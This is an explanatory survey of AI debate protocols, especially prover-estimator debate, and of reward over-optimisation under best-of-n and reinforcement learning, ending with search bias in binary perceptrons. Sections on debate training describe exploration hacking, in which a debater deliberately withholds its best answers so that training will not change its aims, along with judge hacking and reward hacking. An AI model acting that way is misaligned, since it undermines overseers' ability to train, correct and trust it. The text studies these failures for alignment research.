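Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debates of the original without the obfuscation. They give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts, while Bob, the estimator, says only how likely each part is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

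1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims that together decide it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims and for their combinations, so he can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the larger claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses as much. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
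5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with that judgement.

The stakes rise from round to round. Alice also receives a small reward when her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, and that reward is all she earns if both are honest.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false and is equally likely to be any of the ten. He therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is consistent with his zero for the main claim. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1,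 and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so Bob defeats the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

But Bob could give the same probabilities if all ten subclaims were true. He would then be completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so an honest Alice would have little to expose. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim gets the wrong answer with probability at most ε, the main claim gets the wrong answer with probability at most ρ × ε. For the ten-part argument, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error on each subclaim can make the main claim certain to get the wrong answer.

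A claim is more stable when it rests on accumulated evidence. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the twelve do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn it. Bob's least penalised way to deny the claim is to say that two of the eight are wrong without saying which. He is then off by 25 percentage points on each, so ρ is 4. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round. Bob can spread his error more thinly from one round to the next, but by no more than the same factor, so he eventually loses more than he gained from the initial lie.

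An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### What the theorems promise

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim that comes up, and makes ρ-stable arguments, then after d rounds of splitting her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who limits her average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Soundness does not require stability. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are true.

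Barnes thinks this concedes much of the original problem. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an informal account of the protocol, she pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in *Debate update*. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated protects against obfuscated arguments, but the difficulty was to recognise the honest arguments among them. The protocol still can't handle proofs in which every step has to be right. Irving agreed that the paper should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

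Several pieces of evidence make a conclusion more stable only if they can fail independently. Twelve studies that used the same faulty data set, for example, amount to one study. UK AISI warns that an AI system might supply a lot of evidence that looks independent but comes from a single source. It also warns that human judges share biases, so asking more of them may not help.

Adding pieces of evidence to make an argument stable can also quickly increase the computation needed to estimate it. The theorem's upper limit on Bob's size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and more than 800 billion for twelve, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, and a smaller Bob might do just as well. Bob also needs the same knowledge as Alice. Irving explained in the discussion that the two should be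 the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could lead the debate to points where Bob can't defend himself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then derive a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. If Alice leads and Bob follows, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at every such equilibrium, where ε is now a small number that the user chooses. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, provided neither player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching strategy.

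That margin is narrow. For ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, it is about 2.4 millionths, in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to 1. With these values, the guarantee allows Alice to be wrong on up to 5% of questions and requires that suitable arguments exist for all but 2.4 questions in a million. With ρ = 10, the margin shrinks to one hundred-millionth. These figures come from a proof that is not designed to find the largest possible margin. A training run that misses them may still produce an honest system, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

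### A good opponent exists, but training has to find it

For the soundness half, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a capable Bob exists for every Alice by constructing him. They start with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. If a small program that can consult Alice can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference and look for another such program. They show that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. The final Bob may be unable to find a single flaw, but on average Alice can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth, so she can't profit by betting against them.

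Each adjustment requires the true answers, though, which is why the algorithm takes exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot be run". UK AISI suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable and invites researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. The proof still rules out the possibility that Bob would need vastly more computation than Alice. But the existence of an efficient strategy for Bob doesn't help much if training has to find it by trial and error.

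Another advantage of the construction over ordinary training is that it changes Bob's probabilities directly, as if they were stored in a table with an entry for each pair of question and answer. The error is a convex function of those entries, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so small downhill steps lead close to the lowest point. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters instead, and the error is not a convex function of those. UK AISI writes in its alignment team's agenda that learning theory can be used to tell when training gets close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex. It hopes that theories designed for neural networks will eventually do better.

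Having two learners adds another difficulty, because each one's best strategy changes as the other learns. Irving and colleagues noted that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments for lack of practice, and then lose to the next dishonest argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns against an opponent who has had time to adapt. This approximates the order of moves in a Stackelberg equilibrium but does not ensure that Bob finds his best response.

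A debater can also fail to improve because it never tries the right move. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a system has tried and been rewarded for. Suppose a decisive rebuttal exists, but Bob would produce it only once in 100,000 debates on average. In a run of 20,000 debates, there is an 82% chance that he never uses it, in which case training cannot strengthen it. Meanwhile, training strengthens Alice's use of the false claim because she keeps winning with it.

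A capable system could bring about the same result on purpose. In *exploration hacking*, a system deliberately avoids its best answers during training so that training won't reinforce them and change its later behaviour. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a debater might be able to find the counterargument that exposes a flaw but choose not to, so the debate ends with the wrong conclusion. This can happen even if every strategy that earns the highest possible reward is safe.

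UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that training can change an AI system's aims in response to what the system does, whereas standard game theory takes the players' aims as fixed. A debater that understands this may be willing to lose a debate to avoid being changed. Such a loss would be a mistake at the equilibrium of the debate game, but not in the larger game the system would be playing, which includes the effect of training on its aims. The agenda treats this kind of behaviour, called exploration hacking, as an open question, including whether it occurs in practice.

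### Debate experiments

Earlier experiments gave some encouragement, such as the improvement reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). But UK AISI notes that positive results beyond a simple two-turn exchange had been hard to get, even with the leading models of 2024. The studies it cites used rules close to the original debate rules, without an estimator.

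In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small for 2026. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so Alice received about 20 updates.

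They trained Bob to reduce the squared difference between his probabilities and the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. He would have less help in real use, where nobody has reliable verdicts on subclaims halfway through an argument. Even so, his accuracy stayed near 60% without a clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and the KL divergence between her and the starting model remained almost flat, so her behaviour had hardly changed.

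Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest ran for four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50% even though he had the passage in front of him.

Guan and Hou's training runs show that correct incentives on paper are not enough. If Alice can't write sensible subclaims to begin with, the rewards are mostly noise, and neither debater gets a signal that would lead towards equilibrium. Guan and Hou also conclude that the incentives of the game don't match what gradient training can learn, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because Alice hardly changed and had barely started to learn, let alone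 converged on a bad strategy. The researchers list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they did not measure obfuscation.

*RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a research update from July 2026, reports that reinforcement learning on debate games made the proposed answers more accurate, but that the judge could also be exploited. Accuracy can improve on average even if training stops far from the honest equilibrium.

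Irving thinks that most experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer to run fewer debates, with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin does not establish that.

### Evidence that training has converged

UK AISI's plan for debate combines theory with experiment. The theory would supply *asymptotic guarantees*, proofs that a system will meet a specification given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The institute also wants evidence that training will converge. It thinks experiments on current models alone may be too weak to justify trust in later ones, and full formal verification may be too hard.

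A sketch of a safety case by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) shows where each kind of evidence belongs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As UK AISI summarises the sketch, a developer who relies on debate has to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
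- The system will go on behaving in much the same way after release.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety in the intended use.

The theorems about prover-estimator debate support claims about what the game rewards, but they don't establish that the systems have learned to play it well. A developer can't infer that from correct rules. Whether being right most of the time is enough depends on the use, since a system might be able to choose where its few remaining errors fall.

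Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, because a capable Bob keeps it low if she is often wrong. But her payoff can also be high because Bob plays badly, in which case she could be wrong on a large share of questions. A high payoff is therefore good evidence only once someone has shown that Bob is close to his best response.

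UK AISI proposes to test whether Bob is playing below his ability by freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If Alice's reward falls substantially, Bob had been playing below his ability. If it hardly changes, that is some evidence that he had been doing his best, though he may have failed again to find a better strategy, or held back again. UK AISI also suggests using best-of-n with a trusted model to estimate how much a debater could gain by exploring more. If the trusted model finds rebuttals that Bob never used, training stopped too early. If it finds none, such rebuttals may still exist, because a trusted model is often weaker than the system it checks.

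## How selecting harder on a proxy changes what is selected

Searching for plans with higher proxy scores selects for both true value and error. The score is U = V + X, where V is a plan's true value and X is the error, the amount by which the score overstates that value. A plan that scores 10 may be worth 9 with an error of 1, or worth 2 with an error of 8. Someone who sees only the score can't tell these plans apart, so the result of selecting hard depends on which kind is more common among the highest-scoring plans.

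### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum U is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 plans has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the expected true value is about 2.3.

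| Candidates (n) | Expected score of the winner (U) | Expected true value of the winner (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

In this model, selecting harder keeps helping, but the winning plan is only half as good as its score suggests. Gao and colleagues show that, more generally, the fraction of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and X. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, that fraction would be a tenth, and the best of 1,000 plans would score about 10 but have a true value of about 1. A user who took the score at face value would be badly disappointed, but would still have no reason to select less.

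The share of bad plans also falls as the threshold rises. If we call a plan bad when its true value is below average, half of all plans are bad. In the original example, a quarter of the plans that score above 0 are bad, and fewer than 2% of those that score above 3 are bad.

### Heavy-tailed errors

These results depend on how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations also exceed five. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are an example.

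Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, studied a user who picks at random among the plans that score at least t, and then raises t. This is equivalent to drawing independent candidates and taking the first acceptable one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the proofs. Both results assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average:

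- *Heavy-tailed error.* Expected V returns to its average before selection if X is subexponential and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. Subexponential means, roughly, that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible. The condition on the tails is that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some power p greater than 1.
- *Light-tailed error.* Expected V grows without limit if V has no upper bound and X has a tail lighter than every exponential, so that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero. V itself can have any kind of tail.

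Some errors, such as those with an exactly exponential tail, meet neither condition. If both tails are heavy but V's is sufficiently heavier, selecting harder on the proxy favours true value almost entirely, rather than error.

Tails matter because they determine how a plan is most likely to reach a high score. A normal density is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so large deviations are disproportionately rare. A plan with true value V = 3 and error X = 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as one with V = 0 and X = 6, although both score 6. High scores therefore mostly combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error.

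If both densities instead fall as e^(−√z), reaching a score of 100 through error alone is about 63 times as likely as reaching it with 50 each from true value and error, so most high scores come almost entirely from one source. If V also spreads only half as widely as X, a true value above 100 is about 46 times as rare as an error above 100, and for a threshold of 400 the ratio is about 2,800. Raising the threshold from 100 to 400 therefore makes excellent plans four times as valuable, but over sixty times as rare relative to plans with huge errors. In the limit, nearly every accepted plan is an ordinary plan with an enormous error, and the share of bad plans returns to its level before selection.

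Thomas and Kwa show an example in which mild selection raises expected V and stronger selection then removes that gain. Expected V therefore peaks at an intermediate level of selection, which doesn't happen in the normal model.

"Catastrophic" here means that selection loses all its benefit. One reader objected to Thomas and Kwa that an outcome no worse than the starting point isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that independent errors can't push expected V below its starting point, and that they wanted to know whether selection could fail even under that favourable assumption. A model can explain how selection does harm only if its errors depend on true value.

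### Measuring how far selection has gone

For best-of-n, the number of candidates measures how hard someone has selected. Training has no such number, but KL divergence works for both. It is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over the plans that the new distribution produces, in units called nats. If no two plans have the same score, best-of-n has a KL divergence of

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

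We can derive this by ranking each plan by u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. Before selection, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The winner's u has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) over winners, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

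For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats, so a million candidates give 12.8. If plans can tie, the formula is an upper bound. In the base-conversion example, 60% of the programs generator X writes pass all five tests. Selecting on those tests can therefore move its output by at most ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5 nats, however many candidates it writes.

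When scores are normally distributed, the expected highest score grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Experimenters therefore often plot results against d = √KL, treating it as a distance from the starting model.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes with this distance, using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. They had it compare pairs of answers and used the resulting 100,000 comparisons, less a tenth kept back for testing, to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results, with different values of α and β for each method:

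- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The gold score starts at zero, rises, and later falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the slope of the gold score to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the score returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1, and the gold score returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates.

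Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions also held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion.

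Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same change in score, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of against KL divergence.

They interpret α as reflecting regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, and attribute most of the later decline to extremal Goodhart. Independent normal noise could not have produced a decline. Their example of extremal Goodhart is a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

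*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with the win rate according to GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Neither experiment measured the gap between a model's judgement and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

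### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often include a KL penalty in training. They maximise the average of U minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model, where λ sets how strongly moving away from that model is penalised. The penalty is meant to keep the model giving the kinds of answers for which the proxy is accurate.

If V and X are independent and normal, weakening the penalty by lowering λ selects for true value just as it would if the proxy had no error. The best policy multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(U/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Since U = V + X, the factor is e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ), and because V and X are independent, the part from X doesn't change the distribution of V. The model does move further from its starting point than it would without error, because it also selects for higher X, which adds no true value. Kwa and colleagues state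 a broader version of this result for light-tailed V and X.

If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above a large t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If the model is changed so that 1% of its answers score above 1,000, and is otherwise left alone, the average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two random answers. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average rises by at least as much, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

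This works because the number of nats needed for a rare answer grows with the logarithm of its rarity, and for a heavy tail that logarithm rises more slowly than the score. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), both changes would need about 10 nats, and moving further out would not reduce that number.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V is light-tailed, its average stays close to its starting value when the KL divergence is close to zero. A developer could therefore see an enormous reward and a tiny KL divergence in a model that is no more useful than before. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squares of the new probabilities. In the 1% example, that divergence is about 100,000, so any reasonable limit on it would rule out the change.

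But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. To find one, training would have to come across answers that the starting model gives once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score highly, and that training may instead end far from the starting model, possibly with a high V. In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

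### Measurements from 2026

Newer models show the same effects, but not on every task. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reused the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, up to 300,000. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to the square root of either ln M or the KL divergence, whichever was smaller. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-n and a method that reweights answers by their scores.

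Under this formula, collecting more data helps only a little. Once the KL divergence exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only about 2.3 nats. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, such as from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

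*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that performance in best-of-n selection rises and then falls as n increases. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking even when success is measured by how often its answers win a comparison.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined how common such declines are, using 13 public reward models and five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. For three others, picking a program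 at random was 7.6 to 17.1 points more accurate than picking the highest-scoring of 32. One of these was Nemotron-340B, whose name indicates 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

Gui and colleagues also had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline up to 256 candidates. When the Tulu reward model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. But the decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question, so the change in input format may have caused much of it.

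Over-optimisation can also affect physical safety. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot choose among up to 75 short movements at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety. They added errors to these predictions and compared the results with those of an accurate simulator, over ten attempts at each of 60 tasks.

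On average, more candidates still helped a little. With the faulty simulators, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with the accurate simulator. Safety violations fell from 10.3% of attempts to 9.1%, but the accurate simulator would have reduced them to 4.5%. On some tasks, more candidates made the results worse. When the task was handing over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect, and with only ten attempts, the result for each task is very uncertain.

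A more systematic test isolated the cause. The robot started from the same saved situations and considered only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The number of chosen movements that broke a safety rule rose from 95 when the robot chose among five candidates to 161 when it chose among 75. A filter based on the simulator's predictions cannot remove these movements, because they have all already passed it.

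### Are real errors bounded or light-tailed?

A developer might reply that the heavy-tail theorem has no practical importance, because a reward model's scores are bounded, and if its errors are bounded or light-tailed, selecting harder should keep helping. For example, if the errors are bounded so that no score overstates a plan's value by more than 1, every plan with a score of 10 is worth at least 9.

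Kwa and colleagues found some support for light tails. They examined the scores a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and a smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text. Both distributions looked roughly normal. The shape of Starling's score distribution for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

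But a sample of 16,000 answers will usually miss a flaw that affects one in a million, which best-of-n would start to find at around a million candidates. In simulations, Gui and colleagues added errors with tails of different weights. The heaviest tail produced a clear decline by 512 candidates. With a much milder heavy tail, there was still steady improvement at that point, though the same theory predicts that the gains will eventually disappear.

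True value may also have a ceiling, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Gui and colleagues work out what a very high score implies in that case under several kinds of error. The percentages below apply their results to an invented example in which half of all candidates are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0).

| Error | Chance that an extremely high-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
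| Normal, independent of V | Approaches 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) with scale 1, independent of V | Levels off at 73% |
| Student's t (heavy tail), independent of V | Returns to 50% |
| Normal, but with a wider spread for wrong answers | Approaches 0% |

The last row shows why light tails are not enough. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 is right 67% of the time, but one that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time, and one that scores 6 less than 0.1% of the time. The highest scores go to wrong answers because only their errors vary enough to produce them. Even with only 100 candidates, the top score exceeds 4 about 70% of the time.

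Even reducing the proxy's error can do harm if it is reduced for the wrong plans. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right about every plan more than one unit from average. For the rest, the error has a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 or more is then over a million times as likely to come from a mediocre plan with a large error as from an excellent one. Expected V no longer grows without limit as the required score rises. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it works out to 1, because the best of the mediocre plans need the least error to reach a given score.

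If reward models are light-tailed, this kind of dependence may explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues consider it the most likely explanation, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the public ones too. A reader of Thomas and Kwa gave a reason to expect dependence in human judgement. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally informative, but not if the proposal skilfully manipulates the expert, and there is no reason to expect the resulting error to behave like random noise.

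The programming results support this view. One of the models that made best-of-32 worse than a random choice was a Starling model of the same size as the one with roughly normal scores. When Gui and colleagues used only the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on n would help, they did no better than chance. They predicted it well once they also knew which answers were correct. In the robot experiment, the only fault in one of the simulators was normally distributed noise in the positions of objects, yet larger n still led to more missed violations.

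*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in a different sense from Kwa and colleagues. It recommends more cautious selection when scores have a heavy tail, but it rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many answers score near 1. Scores can have a heavy tail in this sense whether or not the errors are heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

Capping the score doesn't limit how far it can overstate a candidate's true value. If scores run from 0 to 100 and a disastrous plan has a true value of minus one million, a score of 100 overstates its value by more than a million. With a pass-or-fail check, selecting harder stops mattering once some candidate is almost sure to pass, and the chance of a bad result settles at the share of passing candidates that are bad. Limiting the score can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give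 the example of a trading system, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward ignored their size.

### Stopping short of the maximum

Stopping short of the highest possible proxy score makes an approximate optimiser safer only if it stops before the peak in true value, or not far beyond it. For example, the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2.5. A search that stops at d = 1 has a gold score of 0.8, and searching on to d = 2 would raise it to 1.2. A search that stops at d = 4 also has a gold score of 0.8, but searching on to d = 5 would reduce it to 0, no better than a random answer.

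Best-of-n can't easily push optimisation very far, because its KL divergence grows so slowly with the number of candidates. On this curve it would need about 24 million candidates to reach d = 4 and about 200 billion to reach d = 5. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each step builds on the last. But the limit on best-of-n doesn't help if the proxy is poor enough. For three of the reward models in the programming test, accuracy was already falling at the second candidate.

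The proxy score rises on both sides of the peak in true value, so it does not reveal which side a search is on. Finding out requires a measure of true value that was not used in the selection. Early stopping and quantilisers are meant to keep a search from passing the peak. A system that stays before the peak only because its search is weak may pass it as soon as it gets more computing power.

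## Why the solution a search finds is not a random acceptable one

Local search and gradient training usually reach some acceptable plans far more often than others, unlike drawing plans independently until one passes. The plans they reach most often can be a tiny minority of the acceptable ones, and may be better or worse than the rest.

### Rare clusters in the binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is a neural network simple enough for mathematicians to compare the full set of solutions with the ones that algorithms find. It has n inputs, each +1 or −1, and one weight per input, also +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Training has to find a solution, which is a set of weights that gives the right answer on every training pattern. Physicists calculate that if the patterns and answers are random and n is large,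 a solution almost certainly exists with fewer than about 0.83 patterns per weight, and almost certainly doesn't with more.

The same kind of calculation suggests that these solutions should be very hard to find. Nearly all are isolated, meaning that no other solution lies within a few weight changes, so nothing indicates when a local search is close to one. Yet *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four simple algorithms that succeed with up to 0.69 to 0.75 patterns per weight, in time nearly proportional to the size of the problem.

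A rough calculation shows why typical solutions are isolated. In the symmetric perceptron, each pattern's total, divided by √n, must lie between −κ and κ. With n = 1,000,000 weights, 100,000 patterns and κ = 1, changing the sign of one weight moves every scaled total up or down by 0.002. In a typical solution, about 140 totals lie within 0.002 of a limit, and each has an even chance of crossing it, so the probability that every pattern remains satisfied is only about 1 in 2^140. Since there are only a million weights to try, there is almost certainly no other solution one sign change away from a typical one.

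However, if every total in a solution lies between −0.9 and 0.9, changing any 50 weights still leaves a solution. Fewer than one solution in 10^3000 has that much room to spare in this example. But Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that almost all solutions with a fixed margin belong to large clusters, in which a path of single-weight changes connects solutions that differ in a sizeable share of their weights. If there are few enough patterns per weight, one cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight.

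Abbe and colleagues also proved that an efficient algorithm finds a member of such a cluster. The algorithm fixes most of the weights arbitrarily and finds the patterns whose totals are furthest from zero. It then sets the next block of weights by a majority vote among those patterns, which moves most of their totals back towards zero, and repeats this with fewer patterns each time. The proof covers only very easy problems. For κ = 1, the cut-off in the algorithm's definition works out at about three patterns per billion weights. The algorithms that Baldassi and colleagues tested succeed on much harder problems, but the evidence for their success is numerical.

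The algorithms practically always find a member of these clusters, which a random choice among solutions would practically never produce. They also find better solutions. Baldassi and colleagues let one perceptron, the teacher, supply the answers on the training patterns, and measured how often a second one, the student, disagreed with it on new inputs. If the two share 90% of their weights, they disagree on about 20% of new inputs. Every student in the comparison had a perfect training score, but those found by one of the simple algorithms made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions did. However, the only solution that makes no errors is the teacher itself, which is isolated, so a search that favours clusters will almost never find it as long as many other solutions fit the patterns.

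### The overlap gap property

Adding patterns makes the clusters smaller. Baldassi and colleagues calculate that the large connected structure breaks up at about 0.77 patterns per weight, though their methods come from physics and do not prove it. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) notes that nobody knows of an efficient algorithm that works close to the limit of 0.83, though one may exist.

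Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, describes an obstacle that can explain such failures. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two of its nearly optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. For instance, any two might differ in either fewer than 10% of their decisions or more than 40%.

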